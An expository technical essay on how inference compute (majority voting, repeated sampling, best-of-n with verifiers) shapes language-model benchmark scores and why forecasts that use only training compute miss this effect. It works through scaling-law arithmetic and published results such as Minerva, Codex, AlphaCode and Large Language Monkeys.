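# Inference compute as a missing input in AI forecasts based on training compute

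## Training compute, inference compute and forecasts that use only the first

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are often parts of words. In Meta's Llama 3 models, one token covers about four characters of English on average (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). For any run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around the model draws one token at random from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Researchers call this sampling, and one complete answer is a sample. Because the draw is random, the same model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has hundreds of billions of them.

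Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and forecasters try to predict what future models will score. They usually base their predictions on training compute, the arithmetic operations a developer runs once to produce a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts GPT-3 (2020) at 3.1e23 FLOP (3.1 × 10^23) and Grok 4 (2025) at 5e26, a little over three OOM more.

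A trained model also uses computation each time it works on a question. This is called inference compute, or test-time compute, and many forecasts leave it out.

### Two approximations

Training and inference compute are both estimated by counting arithmetic operations. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, mostly multiplies inputs by parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter accounts for roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) to process a token.

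Training costs more per token, because after each forward pass through the model the training program runs a backward pass, which works out how to change every parameter so that the correct next token becomes more probable. The backward pass makes two calculations in each layer, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. That gives 2N + 4N = 6N per training token. For D training tokens:

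training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × N

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used both figures, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the formula for training. The formula fits known cases well. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15e23 FLOP, almost exactly the figure in Epoch AI's table.

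The 2N estimate needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models and for long texts. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its parameters on any given token, so N has to mean the active parameters. Long texts add computation because a transformer also compares each new token with the tokens before it. Kaplan and colleagues estimate this extra computation as 2 × layers × context length × width, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384, the extra term adds about a quarter of one percent at 500 tokens of context and would equal the 2N term at roughly 200,000. So 2N is a good guide to the compute needed for a short answer, but a poor one for a model that reasons over hundreds of thousands of tokens. FLOP also don't capture the whole expense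 of running a model, and a November 2026 report from Epoch AI compares inference hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic speed.

### From compute to a score in two steps

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or score from compute, parameters or data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text: it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with model size chosen well, loss falls as a power of training compute with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the loss by about 11%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters and data:

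loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more data. A, B, α and β come from the fit. Given a training budget, a forecaster can find the N and D that minimize the loss while satisfying 6ND = budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in about equal proportion as the budget grows.

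The first step is to predict loss from compute. The second is to predict benchmark score from loss, usually with an S-shaped curve, since a score can't fall much below chance or rise above 100%. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) uses this method.

Meta used a version of this method before training its largest Llama 3 model. Its researchers trained small models on budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP and fitted a line from training compute to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answers in ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. They then fitted an S-curve from that probability to accuracy, using the older Llama 2 models as extra data points. They extrapolated over nearly four orders of magnitude, to 3.8e25 FLOP, and their forecast was only slightly below the finished model's score. This is one benchmark, and a favourable one, but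 the method succeeded with training compute as its only input.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the middle step of predicting loss and fitted the negative logarithm of accuracy directly as a power law in training compute. On held-out models with up to 6.7 times the compute, their predictions missed by two percentage points on average across twelve benchmarks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces general loss with a measure tied to the task and roughly halves the error of fits on loss or compute. *Sloth* (2024) points out that one family of earlier fits assumes parameters (N) and training tokens (D) affect a benchmark score only through training compute, estimated as 6ND. These papers improve the prediction of scores from training runs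 but give little attention to how the model takes the test.

### What the forecast holds fixed

Whoever tests a model must decide how many samples it may draw per question, how long each answer may be, and which answer counts if there are several. These questions hardly arise in the Llama 3 forecast, because a ranked multiple-choice test needs no written answer. The tester compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. On tests where the model writes out a solution, one sample of modest length was a common choice for years. A curve fitted to such scores predicts what a larger model will score under the same settings, but the formula does not include those settings.

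It is clearer to write the score with all its inputs:

score = f(training compute, inference compute, test protocol)

Inference compute here means the FLOP spent on one question, which is about 2N times the number of tokens the model reads and writes across all samples, where N is the number of parameters. The protocol covers the prompt, any tools, the number and length of the samples, and the rule for selecting an answer. It has to be specified separately because equal compute can produce different scores. Sixty-four answers of 500 tokens use about as much compute as one answer of 32,000 tokens, but there is no reason to expect the same score. Even with the same 64 answers, a tester who returns the most common one will report a different score from a tester who gives credit if any of them is correct.

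A forecast from training compute alone evaluates this function at one protocol, but it doesn't hold inference compute constant. If parameters and data grow together, a hundredfold increase in training compute makes the model about ten times larger, and each token it writes takes about ten times as much compute. This does no harm as long as model size keeps its usual relation to training compute, but that relation has shifted. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two models trained with about the same compute: Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and their own Chinchilla, with 70 billion and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored higher, and by the 2N rule each of its tokens takes a quarter as much compute. Developers have since trained small models on even more data than would make the best use of training compute alone, because small models are cheap to run. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in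 *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that parameter counts have shrunk by a factor of about 0.58 a year relative to the size given by Hoffmann's formula. The same amount of inference compute therefore produces more tokens than it used to.

Forecasts that use only training compute fail more plainly when testers change the protocol. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plots scores against training compute for Google's LaMDA models, with and without a prompt that asks for intermediate steps. Models trained with about 1e23 FLOP or more scored higher when they wrote out the steps. Each of these models therefore has two scores for the same training compute, and no function of training compute alone can return both.

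More recent data show the same pattern on a larger scale. Ruiloba Portilla grouped benchmark results by training compute and by the number of tokens used in the test. Within a group, scores rose with tokens and then levelled off, while groups with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. These are averages over the best models in each group, which also differ in release date and training method, so they can't isolate the effect of tokens. But they suggest that neither input makes the other redundant, whatever the rate at which one can substitute for the other.

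### What the extra samples cost

The arithmetic helps explain why inference compute was easy to leave out. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google presented in 2022, is an example. Wei and colleagues and Epoch AI's table both give 2.5e24 FLOP for its training, which corresponds to about 770 billion tokens under the 6ND rule. Writing one token takes 2 × 540 billion, or about 1.1e12 FLOP. This example assumes 500-token answers and ignores the compute used to read the question.

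| What the model writes | Inference compute (FLOP) | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.4e14 | 0.00000002% |
| 64 answers to one question | 3.5e16 | 0.000001% |
| One answer to each of 5,000 questions | 2.7e18 | 0.0001% |
| 64 answers to each of 5,000 questions | 1.7e20 | 0.007% |

A tester who draws 64 samples instead of one uses 64 times as much inference compute to get a score, an increase of nearly two orders of magnitude. The whole test still uses less than one ten-thousandth as much compute as the training run.

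A database of training runs wouldn't show the compute spent on a benchmark, which isn't a property of the model. Epoch AI's table, for example, has columns for a model's developer, publication date, training compute and hardware. Adding the benchmark compute to the training figure wouldn't help either, because an increase of 0.007% is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, even an entry marked "Confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction.

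The same documentation describes a method that reverses the forecast, estimating training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI may use it when a developer hasn't disclosed enough about a training run, relying on curves fitted to other models. If one of the model's scores came from many samples or very long answers, and the curve came from single short answers, the estimate would be too high because it would attribute the effect of extra inference compute to training. Epoch AI recommends excluding these estimates from studies of how benchmarks relate to compute, since they already rest on benchmark scores.

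### One answer and all answers

Inference can still use a lot of compute in total. By the same arithmetic, PaLM's inference compute would match its training compute after about 4.6 billion answers of 500 tokens, and popular services generate a great deal of text. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time were training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens. A training token takes three times as much compute as an inference token, so a year of inference and a training run used about the same amount of compute. Usage has grown since Altman gave that figure. Even before chatbots became popular, Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 to inference,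 as cited in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025).

A company's total inference compute matters for its budget and for the demand for chips, but forecasts of benchmark scores should use the compute spent on a single question, because that is what can raise a score. A company's total may grow tenfold because it has ten times as many users, with no effect on any benchmark. A laboratory that tests an unreleased model with 64 samples per question may change the score a good deal while barely changing its total. From here on, inference compute means the compute spent on one question unless the text says otherwise.

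A model may score above a forecast based on training compute for several reasons. Better data or algorithms may have improved performance per training FLOP more than the forecaster expected. The S-curve may have been the wrong shape for that benchmark. Or the testers may have let the model use far more compute per question than the models behind the curve had used. Estimating how much this last cause contributed to past forecast errors, and whether including inference compute as a separate input would improve forecasts, first requires understanding how extra inference compute raises scores. The simplest case is to have a model answer the same question many times and choose the final answer by vote.

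## Majority voting over many sampled answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting over sampled answers at Google, under the name self-consistency. The method needs no further training and no second model. The steps are:

1. Write a prompt with a few worked examples, each of which spells out its reasoning and then states the answer in a fixed phrase. The model tends to answer a new question in the same form.
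2. Draw k samples at a non-zero temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always takes the most probable next token, which researchers call greedy decoding. At higher values less probable tokens get more of a chance.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample and discard the reasoning.
4. Count the final answers and return the most common one.

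"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" includes a word problem that asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Under greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled answer, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both samples reached the correct answer, 25. Majority voting relies on the idea that sound reasoning can take several routes to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

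Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and compared the majority vote with a single greedy answer. PaLM's score rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a harder set of algebra questions, and from 85.2% to 88.7% on ARC Challenge. A much weaker 20-billion-parameter model rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. These models are long out of date, but the comparison isolates the effect of inference compute, which rose 40-fold, or 1.6 OOM, while the parameters and training compute stayed fixed. Most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples.

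### What the vote converges to

A model can reach the same final answer by many reasoning paths, and the probability of that answer is the sum of the probabilities of those paths. Greedy decoding follows a single path, which may not end in the most probable answer. Voting estimates each answer's probability by counting how often it appears among the samples, and the estimate improves as the number of samples, k, grows.

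Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.4 and gives each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3. With three samples, at least two are correct 35.2% of the time. All three differ 21.6% of the time, and a random tie-break picks the correct answer in a third of those cases. Three votes therefore raise accuracy only from 40% to 42.4%. With 64 votes, accuracy is about 74%, and it approaches 100% as the number of votes grows.

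Now suppose that a wrong answer has the 0.4, while the correct answer and another wrong one have 0.3 each. The same arithmetic works against the model:

| Votes | Correct answer at 0.4, wrong answers at 0.3 and 0.3 | Correct answer at 0.3, wrong answers at 0.4 and 0.3 | Average of the two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 3 | 42% | 29% | 36% |
| 64 | 74% | 13% | 43% |
| 256 | 95% | 2% | 49% |
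| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With enough samples, majority voting tends to select the correct answer if it is more probable than any single wrong answer, even if its probability is below one half. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the chance that the correct answer gets more votes than a given wrong one tends to 1 if the correct answer is more probable, to 0 if it is less probable, and to one half if the two are equally probable.

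Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved the corresponding result for a whole benchmark. As the number of votes k grows, the score converges to the share of questions on which the model's most probable final answer is correct. The expected distance from that limit shrinks exponentially, with each extra vote cutting the bound on the distance by a constant factor. Convergence is slower when the model's top two answers to a question are close in probability. More votes cannot take the score past the limit, because the limit depends on the model and its prompt.

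The score need not rise all the way there. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a mix of easy and hard questions made accuracy rise and then fall as votes were added. For example, suppose there are two questions with two possible answers each, and the model is right with probability 0.8 on one and 0.45 on the other. One sample scores 62.5% on average. Eleven votes score about 68%, because accuracy rises to nearly 100% on the easy question and falls by less on the hard one. With more votes, accuracy on the hard question falls toward zero, and the average falls toward 50%.

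### Minerva's scores on MATH

By mid-2022, the effect of voting was large enough to matter for forecasts. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) presented Minerva, three models that Google made by further training PaLM models on mathematical papers and web pages. They tested Minerva both with one greedy answer and with voting on MATH, a set of competition problems for middle and high school students. The last column of the table below applies the 2N rule to answers of equal length.

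| Model | One answer | Voting | Votes per question | Compute for the vote (one 540B answer = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 25.4% | 256 | 4.1 |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6% | 43.4% | 256 | 29.6 |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% | 64 | 64 |

The 62B model with voting beat the 540B model without it by almost ten points. A forecaster who knew only their size or training compute would have ranked the 540B model higher. To get this lead, the smaller model used nearly 30 times as much inference compute per question as the larger one.

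The 540B model was also given less additional training on mathematics than the 62B model, 26 billion tokens against 109 billion, and Lewkowycz and colleagues call it highly undertrained. Its single-answer score is probably lower than a model of that size could have reached. The 8B and 62B models are better matched in this respect. Majority voting over 256 answers from the 8B model scored 25.4%, slightly below the 27.6% for one answer from the 62B model, and used about 35 times as much compute.

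Minerva raised the best published score on MATH from 6.9% to 50.3%, a jump that contradicted published forecasts. Voting added the last 16.7 points, a little under two fifths of the rise, and the rest came from the model and its training data.

Most of the benefit of voting came from the early samples. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that voting reached 97% of its accuracy at large sample counts with 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K. If the 97% holds for the 62B model alone, 64 votes would have scored about 42%, still well above a single answer from the 540B model, but with 7.4 times the compute of that answer. They also estimate that the number of votes needed to identify the most probable answer with 95% confidence is roughly 4 divided by the square of the gap between the top two answers' probabilities. By that rule, 64 votes are enough for a gap of 0.25, and a gap of 0.1 takes around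 400. Many questions have smaller gaps than that, but additional votes move some of them towards the correct answer and others away from it, so average accuracy changes little.

The limit of majority voting was far below the share of problems for which at least one sample had the correct answer. The 62B model's most common answer was correct on 43.4% of the problems, and one of its five most common answers was correct on 64.9%. At least one of the 256 samples had the correct final answer on 84.5%, though some of those samples reached it by faulty reasoning.

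The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Under the same strict matching of answers, the 62B model scored 21.8% with one random sample at the temperature used for voting and 26.5% with a greedy answer. Voting scored 42.0%, a gain of 20.2 points over the random sample or 15.5 points over the greedy answer.

### Voting with reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write a long reasoning trace before the final answer. These reasoning models make fewer mistakes in a single attempt, so voting has less to correct, but it still raised scores on hard tests in 2025. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a single answer with a majority vote over 512 answers on several open models. On AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics competition, voting raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 91.8% to 97.0% and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B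 from 71.7% to 80.1%. On problems from HMMT, a harder student tournament, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 78.9% to 92.9% and Qwen3-32B from 51.9% to 63.3%.

Voting over many samples takes a lot of compute. Fu and colleagues report that raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 additional traces per question and 100 million additional tokens. However, a few votes bring a good part of the gain. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) compares greedy answers with four votes for three reasoning models on AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The average score rose from 64.5% to 71.8% with four votes. One model gained nothing on GPQA Diamond, and individual results are noisy because some of the subsets have only 15 questions.

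A tester can also save compute by stopping early on easy questions. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) keeps sampling until the votes give enough evidence that the leading answer is the model's most probable one. Three identical answers may be enough to stop, while a split vote requires more samples. The average number of votes per question is then a poor guide to the compute used on hard questions.

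Training a model to reason may make voting less useful if it makes wrong answers coincide more often, since such errors are harder to outvote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, which avoids the many other differences that confound comparisons between separate models. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to coincide in all ten comparisons. For the 8B model on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average.

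Across eight models, majority voting over eight answers raised MATH-500 scores by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models had started much closer to 100%, and both groups closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to 100%. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models closed 16% of the gap and the others closed 9%.

This suggests that it is better for forecasters to treat voting as a percentage cut in the error rate than as a fixed gain in points, though the size of the cut varies a lot. In Fu and colleagues' results, 512 votes removed about a quarter of Qwen3-32B's errors on the HMMT problems and two thirds of GPT-OSS-120B's. When accuracy is already very close to 100%, even a large cut adds few points. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 samples. That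 test was small, and it used a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of a program to count votes.

Weighting some votes more heavily than others has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that weighting PaLM's answers by the model's own probabilities gave 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain count. Althoubi tried seven weighting schemes across eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Parascandolo and colleagues, however, report a gain of 1.9 points over plain voting from giving shorter traces more weight. This conflicts with Althoubi's results, which included a scheme based on trace length. Even a gain of 1.9 points is small next to the 7.3 points from plain voting. Fu and colleagues instead discarded samples. Keeping only the tenth of GPT-OSS-120B's traces with the most confident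 endings raised the AIME 2025 score from 97.0% to 99.9% but lowered the HMMT score from 92.9% to 88.9%.

### Free-form answers and shared errors

Voting requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for multiple choice and for AIME, where every answer is a whole number. It is harder for algebra, where the same number can be written as 1/√3 or √3/3. Lewkowycz and colleagues used a computer algebra program to match such answers, which raised the 62B model's voting score from 42.2% to 43.4%. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that these comparisons can take as long as generating the answers.

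Majority voting doesn't work for essays, proofs and computer programs, because two good answers rarely match. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a gain from voting in mathematics will carry over to programming benchmarks. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) proposes a substitute for tasks without matching answers, in which the model produces several reasoning traces in parallel and the software averages their next-token scores to write one joint answer.

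Even where answers are easy to count, a vote can't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than it gives the right answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how common this is on GPQA Diamond for two small models without reasoning training. Taking 64 votes lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, yet the average score rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The percentages of questions include losses of any size, and a model can lose only five points on a question it gets right one time in twenty. But the worst losses, which are real cases of the second worked question above, were 46 and 47 points.

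One can also describe the problem as correlation between the votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws its lessons from a mathematics competition for AI systems, uses the standard formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. If ρ is 0.3, eight samples are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and even an unlimited number are equivalent to only 3.3. The samples are drawn independently, but their errors are correlated when measured across questions, because they all come from the same model, with the same misconceptions. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that giving each sample a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, did not solve this problem.

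Another remedy is to combine votes from different models. Komiyama and colleagues estimate that with unlimited votes GPT-OSS-20B would score 90.0% on AIME 2025 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 73.0%, while a weighted vote of both would reach 93.3%, a gain of one question on a 30-question test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 models had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions.

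## Sampling many answers and selecting one

A vote fails whenever the correct answer is among the samples but isn't the most common one, as happened with Minerva's 62B model on about two fifths of the MATH problems. A tester can try to recover those answers with best-of-n, which scores each of n samples separately and returns the one with the highest score. The scoring usually relies on a verifier, a program or model that judges whether a sample is correct. The verifier may be a set of tests for a computer program, or a second language model that reads the solution to a word problem.

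The accuracy of best-of-n depends on coverage and precision. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. Precision is how reliably the verifier picks out a correct sample when there is one. Best-of-n accuracy cannot exceed coverage, and equals it only when the verifier is perfect.

### Coverage on a single question

Suppose each sample is correct with probability p. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and since the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore:

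pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is 1%, the model has a 63% chance of producing a correct answer within 100 samples and a 92% chance within 250. Each extra sample cuts the probability of failure on a single question by the same factor, so that probability falls exponentially with the number of samples.

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. They drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones and computed:

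pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of sets of k samples that contain no correct one. For example, if 2 of 200 samples are correct and k is 100, a random set of 100 contains neither with probability (100/200) × (99/199), or about 25%, so the estimate is about 75%.

Putting the observed success rate c/n into the first formula gives a biased estimate. If p is 1%, the estimate for 100 tries, based on 200 samples, averages 55%, while the true value is 63%. The estimator with C(n, k) is correct on average.

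### Why the benchmark average rises slowly

Benchmark questions vary widely in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose answers to MATH problems are correct 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples per problem would bring coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, to 96%. Measured coverage is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

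The table below applies the formula to an invented benchmark of four questions, each ten times harder than the one before.

| Samples | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

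Each question goes from nearly certain failure to nearly certain success as the number of samples grows about a hundredfold. This happens at different sample counts for different questions, so over most of the range the average success rate rises by a little under 25 percentage points for every tenfold increase in samples.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found similar curves when they drew up to 10,000 samples per question on mathematics and programming benchmarks. For most models and tasks, this formula fitted well:

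−ln(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. When coverage is high, the left side nearly equals the share of questions still unsolved, so the unsolved share falls as a power law in k. If b is 0.3, for example, taking ten times as many samples only halves that share.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, 2025) explained how the average failure rate can follow a power law even though failure falls exponentially with more samples on each question. If p is the chance that one sample solves a given question, then after k samples the model has probably solved the questions with p well above 1/k but not those with p well below it, so the unsolved share depends on how many questions have p smaller than roughly 1/k. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of questions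 near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Using Brown and colleagues' samples from Pythia, a family of small open models, they confirmed that failure fell exponentially on each of 128 MATH problems while the average followed a power law.

The power law therefore depends on both the benchmark and the model, and it can fail. If no question has a very small p, coverage rises faster than any power law. Brown and colleagues' formula fitted poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend fitting the distribution of p and computing the curve from it. On synthetic data, this cut the relative error in the exponent about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the curve. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, and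 derive pass@k from these. This method needs fewer samples from a new model, but they describe their evidence, from 12 models and 120 questions, as preliminary.

### Three early results

By early 2022, three research groups had shown that many samples and a way to choose among them could raise scores a great deal.

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model for writing code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem has unit tests, which run a program on fixed inputs and check its output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. Codex-S, a version with further training, solved 37.7% with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the unit tests to select one, and 44.5% when they selected the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. Taking 100 samples therefore added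 about 40 percentage points with the tests and about 7 without them. The same tests were used to select and score the samples, so 77.5% is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct.

In October 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and a verifier that needs no tests. They proceeded in three steps:

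1. They trained a GPT-3 model briefly on about 7,500 word problems with written solutions.
2. They drew 100 solutions to each of these problems from the trained model and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct.
3. They trained a second model on the labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one that a verifier model scored as most likely to be correct. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer. The researchers compare this gain to that of a 30-fold increase in model size. By the 2N rule, generating 100 solutions with the small model and scoring each with the verifier takes about seven times as much inference compute as generating one answer of equal length with the large model.

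"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" extrapolated the trend of single-answer scores against model size and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of GSM8K. The paper called this extrapolation naive and used it to argue for better methods. With parameters on a log scale, a straight line from its 6B model's score of 20.6% to that estimate predicts about 39% at 540 billion parameters, the size of PaLM. About six months later, PaLM scored 56.5% with one answer and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 answers. By this rough estimate, extra samples account for about half of the gap between 39% and 74.4%, and better training and prompting account for the rest.

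DeepMind's AlphaCode used far more samples. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested it on programming contest problems, where contestants see one or two example tests but not the hidden tests that decide the result. The system generated up to a million programs per problem and ran them on the example tests, which eliminated about 99%. It then ran the remaining programs on new inputs from a separate model, grouped those that behaved alike, and submitted one from each of the largest groups, up to a total of ten. The table shows the share of problems the largest model solved.

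| Samples per problem | 117 validation problems | 165 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | – |

The solve rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, though it flattened a little at the largest sample counts. These figures are closer to what a user could obtain than Codex's 70.2%, because AlphaCode chose its submissions without the hidden tests, although it still had ten attempts to be right. When Li and colleagues picked ten programs at random instead of using the example tests, extra samples brought no improvement.

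All three results predate Minerva's score on MATH, which beat forecasts. They came from programming and grade-school problems, so they didn't show forecasters how much MATH scores would rise. But Cobbe and colleagues did write that, on the trends at the time, even moderate performance on MATH would require an exorbitant number of parameters unless researchers found methods that scale better.

### Coverage and selection on harder tasks

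Brown and colleagues' paper appeared in July 2024, too late for the forecasts of 2020 to 2023, but it measured the effect over a wider range. Its best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects, which a model has to resolve by editing the code so that the project's tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6%, at less than a quarter of the price of one attempt with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7% in the same software framework.

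These figures also measure coverage, since an issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests. A programmer with a new bug often has no such tests yet. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests were unreliable and gave different results on the same code, but leaving those issues out made little difference to the findings.

On tasks without tests, drawing more samples raised coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) much more than it raised the accuracy of the selected answers. Brown and colleagues sampled answers to MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and selected among them by majority vote, with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and with a combination of the two. Going from 100 samples to 10,000, which takes a hundred times as much inference compute, raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4% but raised the best accuracy from selection only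 from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Very high coverage on such tests should also be read with some caution, because a model that makes thousands of guesses at a short numerical answer may hit it by luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and found sound reasoning in over 90%, but that is weak evidence about a model 50 times smaller on harder problems.

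Training also changes the coverage curve, and can make extra samples more valuable, at least for a while. Li and colleagues found that larger AlphaCode models gained more points from each tenfold increase in samples. Brown and colleagues found that models from one family had curves of about the same shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis, so a weaker model needed a roughly fixed multiple of a stronger one's samples to reach the same coverage. Both findings can hold if the AlphaCode models were on the lower part of an S-shaped curve, which gets steeper as coverage rises. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which more training data makes the hardest questions rarer and the pass@k curve steeper, up to a limit set by the questions' intrinsic difficulty.

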